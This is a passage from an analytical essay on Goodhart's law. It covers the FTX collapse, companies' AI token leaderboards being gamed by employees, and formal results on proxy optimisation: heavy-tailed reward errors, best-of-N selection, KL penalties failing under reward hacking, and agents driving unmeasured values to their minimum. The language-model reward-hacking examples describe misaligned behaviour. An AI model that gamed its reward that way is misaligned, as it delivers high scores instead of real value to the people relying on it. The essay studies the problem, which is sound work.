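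CoinDesk published its report on November 2, 2022. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, replied that the balance sheet was incomplete. The rival exchange Binance then announced that it would sell its FTT, and Ellison offered to buy it. Uncertainty about the token led people to withdraw billions of dollars from FTX, according to Axios' *U.S. securities regulator alleges price manipulation by FTX* (2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11. CoinDesk (2023) credits the balance sheet with bringing down the $32 billion business.

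The overvalued tokens only partly explain the collapse. FTX could not pay its customers because it had let Alameda use their money, including more than $8 billion that customers had deposited in bank accounts Alameda controlled. The quoted value of FTT made Alameda look able to repay what it owed. Much of this account rests on the SEC's allegations, but Ellison and FTX's technology chief, Gary Wang, agreed to settle the SEC's charges against them (SEC, 2022).

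### The token leaderboards of 2026

By early 2026, several large technology companies were measuring their employees' AI use in tokens. A token is a piece of text that an AI model reads or writes, and OpenAI estimates its length at about four characters.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, named after Anthropic's AI model Claude. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that it tracked the token use of more than 85,000 employees, listed the top 250 and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". Together, the employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. Meta had also made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation of its staff for 2026, so some employees had more to gain than a title from looking like heavy users.

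Employees could produce tokens for free by leaving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, running for hours, but Meta had to pay for the tokens. The top user got through 281 billion, which would cost about $1.4 million at Munis's rate of $5 per million. At that rate, the whole company's use would have cost about $300 million. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, estimates $900 million at list prices, and perhaps $100 million or more with a discount. All these figures are rough. Wasted tokens did more harm than pins made from scrap, because they used up money that the company could have spent on something else.

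Employees who inflate their scores can tell a reporter why they did it, unlike an AI system that does the same. An engineer at Microsoft told Gergely that they asked an AI questions the documentation already answered, had it build features only to throw them away, and gave it jobs that would have been faster to do by hand. The engineer was fairly new and did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The top 20 on Microsoft's own leaderboard included vice-presidents who rarely wrote code and often spent most of the day in meetings.

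Salesforce showed its engineers a minimum expected spend of $170 a month across two AI tools. Some engineers asked the tools to build products they would never ship, and many looked up their colleagues' spending so they could spend slightly more than average. At Meta, engineers said that people at the top of the leaderboard for AI use were doing throwaway work, and one blamed some outages on careless use of AI to write code.

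Amazon's leaderboard, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity with Kiro, the company's AI coding platform. Some employees tried to climb it by giving agents meaningless tasks, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes others using MeshClaw, an internal tool for creating agents, to automate unnecessary work.

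A count can become a target even when the company says it isn't one. Amazon had told employees that token use would not affect their performance reviews. *'That doesn't sound very healthy'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that several still worried that managers were watching. Their worry had some basis, since one employee told the news site 404 Media about cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough.

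### Why the leaderboards closed

Meta's leaderboard went offline within two days of the first press report in April 2026. According to a notice on the page, this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Meta told Munis that the employee had taken the leaderboard down voluntarily, without being asked. Gergely suspects that Meta had realised how much waste it was causing. LeadDev's *The tokenmaxxing hype didn't last long* (2026) also attributes the closure to concerns about rewarding token use instead of results.

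Amazon closed KiroRank on May 29. It told employees internally that the board had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, gave some support to this suspicion when he said the board had created extra costs despite "good intentions". He asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

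Amazon also played down the board. A spokesperson called it an informal tracker that a group of employees had built, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon shuts down employee-built KiroRank leaderboard* (2026). The company told Fortune (2026) that the board was still a trial version and only some employees had used it.

These explanations may all be partly true. A leaderboard could get people to try a tool in its first few weeks and then mostly produce waste. LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down* reports that Amazon has moved to a measure called "normalised deployments". A deployment is a release of code into use, so it is closer to what the company wants than a token is. An engineer might still raise the count by splitting one release into several, depending on how Amazon normalises it.

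### Did counting tokens do any good?

In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, 58% of respondents said that their organisation measured AI's impact by token use. 57% called this an ineffective way to judge real value, and 19% called it effective. Many organisations seem to have been using a measure that their own engineers distrusted. The survey collected only opinions, so it doesn't show how much useful work the tokens produced.

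*A 50-year-old economics law* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a working paper on more than 100,000 software developers, which found that coding agents increased the number of lines of code by 741% but the number of software releases by only 20%. Each release came with about seven times as many lines as before. Lines of code are not tokens, and some of the new releases may have been bigger or better than the old ones. But a company that judged its progress by the amount of code would have greatly overestimated the gain, even if nobody was trying to game the number. The 20% increase is still a benefit if the extra releases were worth having.

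The best defence of the leaderboards is that they were meant to get people to try something new. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that most people won't change how they work without an incentive. At the low end, a token count is a decent proxy for whether an employee has tried the tools. Someone who has used no tokens hasn't, and someone who has used a few hundred thousand probably has.

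Token counts become a worse measure of adoption as they rise. Once someone uses the tools every day, another billion tokens is no further evidence that they have tried them, but the leaderboard still counts every token in full. A list of the top 250 users also gives little encouragement to someone who has never opened the tool and has no hope of making the list. If the aim was to get more people using AI regularly, the companies could have counted how many people used it in a given week. Leaving an agent running overnight would not inflate that number, although people could still inflate it by asking one pointless question a week.

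Ankit Jain, a company founder quoted in LeadDev, blames the failure on managers who judged performance by a measure meant for introducing the tools. This fits what employees at Microsoft and Amazon said, several of whom were more worried about a low score than excited about a high one.

One long-serving Meta engineer, who offered Gergely a different theory, suspects that Meta wanted more records of people using AI so that it could train its next coding model on them. If so, token use was closer to Meta's true goal than it looked. But records of people asking for things they didn't want would presumably make poor training data.

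Shopify, an e-commerce company, seems to have had a better experience. It built a token leaderboard in 2025, and its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asked the biggest spenders what they were using the tokens for, so anyone running agents for no reason would have had to explain it. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. If an employee's spending jumps within a day, Shopify now cuts off their access until they confirm that they meant to spend that much. Thawar has also found it more useful to look at which developers have the highest cost per token, because they turned out to be doing in-depth work.

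Thawar's account is encouraging, but it comes from the person who ran the scheme. To find out whether a leaderboard helps, a company could give one to some teams and not to others, then compare how many people took up the tools and what they built. There seems to be no such comparison for Shopify, Meta or Amazon. AI use was rising quickly across the industry, so Amazon's employees might have taken up Kiro just as fast without KiroRank. Shopify might have done just as well if Thawar had asked people about their work without publishing a ranking.

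## Statistical proofs: when a higher score stops meaning more value

A token count was a decent guide to whether someone had tried an AI tool, but a poor guide to what the heaviest users were getting done. Mathematicians have studied when to expect a good metric to fail at its highest scores. Their answers depend on how common very large errors in the metric are, and on whether bad options tend to have the largest errors.

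### A rare bad answer with the highest score

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) imagines a language model that can answer a question in three ways. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the worst answer has a lot of.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
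| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among the answers the model normally gives, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.88, so a developer who checked a sample would probably trust the proxy. Gans then lets training push the model towards high rewards. When the push is strong enough, the model gives the bad answer every time, and average quality drops from 0.743 to 0.4.

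The same thing can happen without training, when someone has the model write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, a method called *best-of-N*.

| Drafts | Chance that the bad answer wins | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.84 |
| 20 | 33% | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.47 |

Four drafts usually include at least one good answer, which scores higher than the mediocre ones. Increasing the number of drafts to a hundred usually adds a bad answer that scores higher than all the others.

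### The goal plus an error

The general model is the same as for the hiring firm's aptitude test, *M* = *G* + error, where *M* is the proxy score and *G* is the true value. The errors of Gans's three answers are −0.28, −0.12 and +0.24. As before, optimising means keeping only the options that score above some bar *m*. The errors on the aptitude test followed a bell curve, but errors can have other distributions.

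Assume for now that the error is independent of the goal, so that a bad option is as likely to get a large error as a good one. What matters then is the *tail* of the error, meaning how quickly the chance of an error above *x* shrinks as *x* grows:

- With a bell curve, each further step in *x* cuts the chance by a bigger factor than the last step did.
- With an exponential distribution, each step cuts it by the same factor.
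- With a power law, each doubling of *x* cuts it by the same factor, so a step of fixed size matters less and less.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Formally, that chance multiplied by *e*^(*tx*) grows without limit for every positive *t*. Power laws have heavy tails, while bell curves and exponential distributions have light ones.

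Suppose some options are worth 1 and others are worth 0. A worthless option needs an error above *m* to score above *m*, but a valuable one only needs an error above *m* − 1. The table shows how many times more likely a valuable option is to score above *m* than a worthless one. The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential has a mean of 1, and under the power law the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*².

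| Bar *m* | Bell curve | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 2.7 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 110 | 2.7 | 1.56 |
| 10 | about 15,000 | 2.7 | 1.23 |

With bell-curve errors, raising the bar favours valuable options more and more strongly. With exponential errors, their advantage stays the same however high the bar is. With power-law errors, the advantage disappears as the bar rises, and the options that clear a very high bar are almost the same mixture as options picked at random.

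*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for any goal with an upper and lower limit. As the number of drafts grows, the goal approaches its maximum if the errors follow a bell curve, levels off somewhere above average if they are exponential-type, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

### How quickly each kind of error does harm

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) keep the top fraction *α* of options by score and calculate the correlation between *M* and *G* among them. They introduced the terms weak (useless) and strong (harmful) Goodhart effect.

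If the goal and the error both follow bell curves, the correlation falls to zero, but extremely slowly, and the expected value of the goal keeps rising. Let *ε* be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal. The correlation does not drop much until the selected fraction *α* falls to roughly *e*^(−1/(2*ε*²)). For a metric whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99, that means picking the best of about 50 billion options.

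When errors are exponentially distributed, selecting more strictly by score eventually stops improving the goal. Suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors average 0.1. Keeping the top 10% of options by score gives an average goal of about 0.9, and so does keeping the top 0.001%. Among the top 10%, the correlation between score and goal is exactly zero, so stricter selection neither raises nor lowers the average goal.

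Power-law errors can make the correlation between score and value negative. With a power law, the larger the minimum error required, the further errors tend to exceed it. In one case, an error known to be above *x* averages 1.5*x*. If the bar is a score of 3, a worthless option needs an error of at least 3, so the worthless options that pass have an average score of 4.5. An option worth 1 needs an error of only 2, so those that pass have an average score of 1 + 3 = 4. Among the options above the bar, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average. As the bar rises, the expected true value of the options above it climbs, then drops sharply and ends up back at the average for all options.

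When the goal has a power-law tail too, a very high score is excellent evidence of a very good option if the goal's tail is thicker than the error's. If the error's tail is thicker, optimisation eventually does harm, but this can require extremely strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations, the harm began only when selection was narrowed to about the top one in four million options.

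They couldn't solve the case of log-normal errors, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Their computer calculations suggested that the goal rises, falls and then rises again, though they warned that the numbers might be unreliable. The theorem by Gui and colleagues covers this case and shows that the goal eventually returns to its average, so any second rise must be temporary.

### How narrowly is it safe to select?

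El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/*ρ*² − 1) may be counterproductive, where *ρ* is the correlation between the metric and the goal. A correlation of 0.9 supports keeping roughly the top half, and 0.99 supports keeping the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

These figures are alarming, since few metrics in education or business have a correlation of even 0.9 with what people want. But the rule was derived for a bounded goal with independent power-law errors. It is far too cautious for bell-curve errors, where a correlation of 0.99 was enough to pick one option in billions. It is also too cautious for the calculation in which both tails were power laws, where following it would have meant stopping at the top one in 256. I would treat the rule as a warning about what a correlation can't guarantee, not as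 a limit to apply when the shape of the errors is unknown.

In their simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose stated preferences drift towards what they have already consumed, and the metric underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the metric's correlation with the user's true satisfaction was 0.8. The rule at that correlation is to keep at least the top 75%. The version with the highest metric score had a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available.

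### No, benign, weak and strong Goodhart effects

With bell-curve distributions, the goal keeps improving as the minimum score rises, even though the correlation between score and goal fades to zero among the cases that meet that minimum. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) therefore defines Goodhart effects mainly by what happens to the goal as the minimum score rises.

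| Effect | Correlation between *M* and *G* above the bar | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The definition of "strong" is stricter in the 2025 paper than in the 2024 one. Independent power-law errors that return a bounded goal to its average are strong by the 2024 definition, because optimisation makes things worse past a certain point. They are only weak by the 2025 definitions, because the average isn't the minimum.

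Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. Suppose *G* and the error jointly follow a bell curve centred on zero, with Var(*G*) = *a*, Var(error) = *b* and covariance *c*. At a very high bar *m*, the expected goal is about

(*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) × *m*.

With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, this is 0.8*m*. Options that score above 50 are worth about 40 on average, and the other 10 points are luck. The metric overstates the goal, but the goal still grows without limit as *m* rises, so the effect is benign.

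A covariance of +1 lowers the multiplier to about 0.71, because good options tend to have errors that raise their scores, so error makes up more of a high score. A covariance of −1 raises the multiplier to 1. The metric then tends to underrate good options, so an option that still scores 50 is probably worth about 50.

The result requires Var(*G*) to be greater than Var(error). With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25 and a higher score means a worse option. But an ordinary check would expose that metric, because it would be negatively correlated with the goal before anyone optimised it.

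### When bad options have the wildest errors

Other kinds of dependence between error and quality are harder to spot. Gui and colleagues consider bell-curve errors that average zero at every level of quality but are more spread out at some levels than at others. As the number of drafts grows, the quality of the highest-scoring draft approaches the level with the most spread-out errors. If that level is a bad one, best-of-N does worse than picking at random, as in Arbital's example of ten actions, where the five losing ones had the least accurate estimates. In one of Gui and colleagues' simulated failures, the score still ranked options correctly 83% of the time.

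Heavy tails make this worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but have thicker tails for worse options. In this case, as the minimum score for selection rises, the expected value of the goal among the selected options falls without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi found an example in which lighter tails can do more harm. In it, the goal can't go below zero, and options with a low goal tend to get larger errors. The expected goal above the bar shrinks in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b*−1), where *b* now describes the tail and a larger *b* means a lighter one. Doubling the bar therefore divides the expected goal by four when *b* is 3 and by eight when *b* is 4.

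*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) suggests that whether optimisation helps or hurts depends mainly on the relative thickness of the two tails, though it notes that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions. This seems right when errors are independent of quality. When errors depend on quality, the form of that dependence can matter more than tail thickness.

### Why a penalty for straying can fail

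Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. Because the reward model makes mistakes, developers usually subtract a penalty from its score for straying from the original model. If the original gives answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*) and the new model gives it with probability *P*(*x*), the usual penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum over all answers of *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)). Developers hope this will keep the new model close to the kinds of answers that the reward model scores accurately.

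Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that penalizing a new model for departing from the original can fail completely when errors in the reward have a heavy tail. The new model can get an average reward as high as you like, with a penalty as close to zero as you like, while being no more useful than the original.

A model can raise its average reward by very rarely giving an answer whose reward far exceeds its value. Suppose the new model behaves like the original except that, with probability 10/*t*, it gives an answer with a reward above *t*. This adds about 10 or more to its average reward. The table compares the KL divergence between the two models when the original's rewards have a heavy tail (the chance of a reward above *x* is 1/*x*³) and when they have a light tail (the chance is *e*^(−*x*)).

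| Reward of the rare answers | How often the new model gives them | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Above 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the light tail, the original model is so unlikely to produce extreme answers that producing them even once in 100,000 times is a large change. With the heavy tail, the original model is more likely to produce them, so the penalty is almost zero. Users of the new model would get the same answers as before 99,999 times out of 100,000, and the remaining answer would be worth far less than its reward.

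The proof shows that such models exist, but training might not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both keep growing, in which case the model might become more useful. They also proved that if the goal and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes the model as useful as you like.

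A different penalty can close the loophole. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more severely than KL divergence does. One version is the logarithm of the original model's average of (*P*/*Q*)². In the heavy-tailed example, this version rises from 11.5 to 18.4 as the overrated answers become rarer and more extreme, while the KL divergence shrinks.

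Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than power laws, capping the Rényi divergence also caps the reward, but this doesn't guarantee good answers. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) comes closer to that guarantee with a related penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which limits how much accuracy a reward model can lose when the model it scores changes.

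### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The few reward models that researchers have tested mostly don't seem to produce heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one small and one medium-sized. They used one to score 16,000 chatbot answers, and the rewards roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. If the chatbot gave the best string they found 1% of the time, the KL divergence would be about 13, but the average reward would rise by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and both reward models are old.

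If a reward is light-tailed, its error is usually light-tailed too, but the error may still depend on the quality of the answer. Other researchers have found that optimising a reward model too hard makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because errors depend on quality.

Gui and colleagues looked for failures in public datasets with 32 answers per question, scored by various reward models. They found few clear cases where choosing from more answers made the result worse, and all of them involved writing code. But choosing the best of *N* answers mostly tests how well the score works for the top 1/*N* of answers, so a test with 32 would barely detect a flaw that affects only the top one in 10,000. Even if the flaw made those answers worthless, it would lower average quality by at most 0.3% of its full range.

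The effect of selecting for higher scores may also vary between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) measured the top of the reward distribution for 500 prompts and found large differences. They use "heavy tail" in another sense, for scores with a fixed maximum that many answers come close to. They recommend more cautious selection on such prompts, and simply taking the highest-scoring answer on prompts where high scores are rare.

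### When cheap units create a heavy tail

None of these papers discusses units that take little to produce, so this step is an inference. Suppose the factory manager tries random nail designs, with weights spread evenly between 0 and 10 grams, and uses a kilogram of steel for each design. The number of nails is then 1,000 divided by the weight of one nail in grams. One design in ten weighs less than 1 gram and gives a count above 1,000. One in a hundred weighs less than 0.1 grams and gives a count above 10,000. Designs that exceed a given count become ten times rarer each time that count rises tenfold, which is a power law.

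*Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that dividing by a quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero generally produces a power-law tail. The number of nails made from a kilogram of steel is one kilogram divided by the weight of each nail. If a usable nail weighs at least 5 grams, the kilogram can make at most 200 of them, so a count of 10,000 overstates the usable nails by at least 9,800. A metric that counts every unit in full should therefore have a heavy-tailed error when the material needed per unit can fall almost to zero.

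Units that copy themselves can have the same effect. Suppose a program doubles its copies every hour, and each hour there is an even chance that someone shuts it down. Its chance of reaching about 1,000 copies is about one in 1,000, and its chance of reaching a million is about one in a million.

Scoring the logarithm of the count would turn this power law into an exponential tail, since each tenfold increase would add only a fixed amount to the score. That could help if the count is one part of a larger score. If the count is the whole score, best-of-N would still pick the design with the most pins, because taking the logarithm doesn't change how the options rank.

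Units that take little to make can do harm even when the error has no heavy tail. If the factory's machines can't make anything lighter than 0.1 grams, the count can never exceed 10,000, so the error has no heavy tail. But the lightest designs still have the highest counts, and everything under 5 grams is useless. A manager who picks a design at random gets usable nails half the time. One who tries two random designs and keeps the one with the higher count gets them a quarter of the time, and one who tries ten gets them about one time in a thousand.

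## Proofs about omission: what a maximiser does with values the metric leaves out

The statistical proofs about heavy tails concern errors in a score, while another group of proofs concerns values the metric omits. The simplest models in this group involve no randomness. An agent has limited resources and a metric that leaves out something people care about, so the agent moves resources away from that thing.

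### An agent with 100 to spend

Suppose an agent has 100 to spend. A real unit costs 10, an imitation costs 0.01, and the metric counts both. The agent scores 10 if it buys only real units, but if it buys only imitations, it scores 10,000 and makes nothing of value.

Moving 1 from real units to imitations removes a tenth of a real unit and adds 100 imitations, so the score rises by 99.9. The gain is the same for every 1 moved, so a maximiser moves everything. An agent that moved only 1 would score 109.9 and still make 9.9 real units.

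Making imitations more expensive doesn't help much. If an imitation cost 5, the highest possible score would fall from 10,000 to 20, but the agent would still make no real units. The problem disappears only when an imitation costs at least as much as a real unit.

The metric covers the number of units but not their quality. Quality is an *unmentioned feature*, something that matters to the true goal but does not appear in the proxy.

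### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this kind of example into a general model. They describe the state of the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. People's true utility *U* and a cost function *C* both rise with every feature. Only states with *C* ≤ 0 are possible, so beyond some point one feature can rise only if another falls. The designers give the agent a proxy that rises with some of the features and leaves out the rest.

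Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. Suppose one such feature, say quality, were still above its minimum. The agent could lower quality slightly without changing the proxy, then use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the agent can't have finished. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent searches or how much people care about quality.

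The theorem assumes that lowering an unmentioned feature always frees resources. Suppose the metric counts nails and leaves out the workers' health. If sick workers make fewer nails, a manager who maximises the count will look after them only as long as the factory needs them, and only up to the point where the resources would make more nails if used elsewhere. The theorem doesn't cover this case because, over part of its range, better health reduces the resources needed to make each nail.

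The main example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or below. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the metric, because well-being is extremely hard to measure.

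Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement each at 1 and diversity and well-being each at 7, for a total of 16. These starting values are invented, and no feature can go below zero. If the agent shifts resources evenly, the total rises to 20 when all four features reach 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot a similar rise and fall and find an eventual loss whichever two features the designers choose.

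### What compactness adds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a feature at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, because the feature might not matter much or its minimum might be tolerable. They therefore add a condition called compactness. For any level of utility *u*, the states that satisfy *C* ≤ 0 and are worth at least *u* must form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' minimums. Roughly, if you go far enough in any direction, you either run out of resources or reach a state worth less than *u*.

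The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example of this in *Against Proxy Optimization*. People care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, true utility is *x* + *y*, and resources allow any state with 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. Each extra unit of either uses more resources than the last. Raising *x* from 0 to 1 uses 1 of the 20, while raising it from 3 to 4 uses 8. The best state has both at about 3.32, for a total utility of about 6.64.

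If the agent maximises *x* alone and *y* can't go below 0, it pushes *y* to 0 and raises *x* to about 4.25. The table adds two cases in which beauty can be negative, meaning ugliness.

| Lowest possible *y* | Final *x* | True utility at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

*x* can never exceed 4.32, however much beauty the agent sacrifices, so the gains have a limit but the losses don't. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds if and only if, for every incomplete proxy, the agent will eventually push true utility below any given level, provided that the minimum of an unmentioned feature is low enough.

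Neth also gives a case without compactness. The resource constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* that the agent gives up allows one more unit of *y*, which is worth twice as much, so leaving *x* out of the metric does no harm.

Compactness is more likely when trade-offs get worse as the agent keeps making them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that uses. Compactness holds if every feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows and some technical conditions are met. Falling sensitivity is fairly common in ordinary life, since people usually value the tenth unit of something less than the first.

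### Worse than the best, or worse than the start?

Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition, partly because it is too weak to show that anyone ends up worse off than before. In the example with happiness and beauty, compactness holds and *y* can't go below 0, but the effect of maximising *x* depends on where the agent starts.

| Starting state | True utility at the start | True utility at the end | Loss compared with the start | Loss compared with the best state |
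|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 1.75 | 2.4 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | −0.25 (a gain) | 2.4 |

Somebody who starts at (2, 2) should prefer a crude maximiser of happiness to doing nothing.

Compactness is also too strong, because it rules out any true utility that has a lower limit. Suppose we measure utility by 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*))), which always lies between 0 and 1. It ranks states the same way *x* + *y* does, so an agent that starts at (3, 3) and maximises *x* still makes things worse. But compactness fails, because *x* and *y* can fall forever without utility dropping below 0. Whether a proxy is harmful shouldn't depend on which of these two scales we use.

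Neth proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every possible state that maximises true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance.** Some unmentioned feature is above its minimum now, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Since maximising the proxy drives every unmentioned feature to its minimum, Minimal Balance implies that the agent misses the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it ends up in a worse state than it started in. In Neth's example, the best state with no beauty is worth 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds when the starting state has some beauty and is worth more than 4.25, which is true of (3, 3) but not of (2, 2).

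Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Once we know that the agent will reduce a feature to its minimum, saying that all such states are worse than the present one is almost the same as saying that the agent will do harm. The condition is useful because people can check it one feature at a time. Most would agree that no amount of economic output could make up for having no breathable air, but the same claim about handwritten letters is less obvious.

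The factory's pins also show the difference between missing the best state and ending up worse than the start. Pins made from scrap left the builders with as many nails as before, while pins made from scarce steel left them with fewer. Neth calls the shortfall from the best state the ideal proxy loss, and the shortfall from the start the actual proxy loss. The ideal loss is also the most value worth giving up to measure and maximise the true goal instead. In the example with happiness and beauty, that is 2.4.

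These theorems concern where the agent ends up, and Neth points out that they don't establish how long it takes to get there. The recommendation site in the example above improved a great deal before it got worse, so someone who stopped the agent halfway would have reason to be pleased with the metric.

### Metrics that leave nothing out

Adding every feature to the metric may not be enough, because the designers also have to weigh the features against each other. Suppose the agent in Neth's example maximises *x* + *wy*, where the correct weight *w* is 1.

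| Weight on *y* | Final *x* | Final *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 0.5 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 0.1 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 0.05 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

Halving the weight costs very little. Dividing it by 20 costs as much as leaving beauty out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies of this kind in general. It considers all the states in which no feature can be increased without reducing another. If the designers guarantee only that the agent wants more of every feature, the agent may end up at or near the worst of those states. A blog post explaining the paper, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, gives the example of an agent that buys ingredients for a restaurant. The agent wants to serve more meals and have happier customers, yet it may buy such cheap food that it sacrifices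 customer satisfaction completely.

In another of their examples, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People rate the four possible settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a crash. The agent agrees with the first three ratings but rates the crash 1, so it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect, a single wrong rating is enough to allow the worst outcome. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so an agent could agree with people about 99.9999% of them and still cause the crash.

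This theorem shows that such an agent is possible, but not that training is likely to produce one. The blog post admits that an optimist could call the constructions unnatural. Estimating the likelihood requires assigning probabilities to the value functions that training might produce. A natural choice is to treat simpler functions as more likely. But a function's simplicity depends on the programming language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

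The result also depends on measuring accuracy by the share of states that the agent rates correctly. If instead no rating were wrong by more than 0.05, the agent's preferred state would be at most 0.1 worse than the best one, because the agent could overrate its choice by at most 0.05 and underrate the best state by at most 0.05. Cross and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee such accuracy for every state, since a test could easily miss an error that affects very few of them.

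An agent that cares a little about the true goal does less damage than one that cares only about the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt an economic model of employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among aspects of quality, guided partly by the evaluation and partly by the true goal. They prove that it still puts too little effort into the aspects the evaluation misses.

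"Too little" can mean only slightly too little. Suppose quality has two equally important aspects, the evaluation covers one, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort put into it. With 100 units of effort, the best split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. An agent that gives equal weight to the evaluation and the true goal splits its effort 80 and 20, for a total of 13.4. One that follows only the evaluation puts all its effort into the aspect it covers, for a total of 10. Wang and Huang compare their agent with the best possible one, not with having no agent, so an agent that falls short by their standard may still be well worth using.

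They also argue that evaluation gets harder as agents use more tools, because each tool can go wrong by itself or in combination with another. If every pair matters, 10 tools give 55 things to check and 100 tools give 5,050. Evaluators who can check five things per tool would cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. This drop would be alarming if the unchecked combinations mattered about as much as the rest, but many might hardly matter.

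### How much information a safe objective needs

If the designers discover the imitations that cost 0.01, they can forbid them. The agent will then look for the next cheapest thing that still counts as a unit, which might cost 0.02. To prevent this, the designers have to rule out everything that counts as a unit and costs less than 10, including imitations nobody has invented yet.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much information designers would have to supply. They consider "consequentialist" objectives, which score outcomes instead of actions. Such objectives are attractive because someone can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

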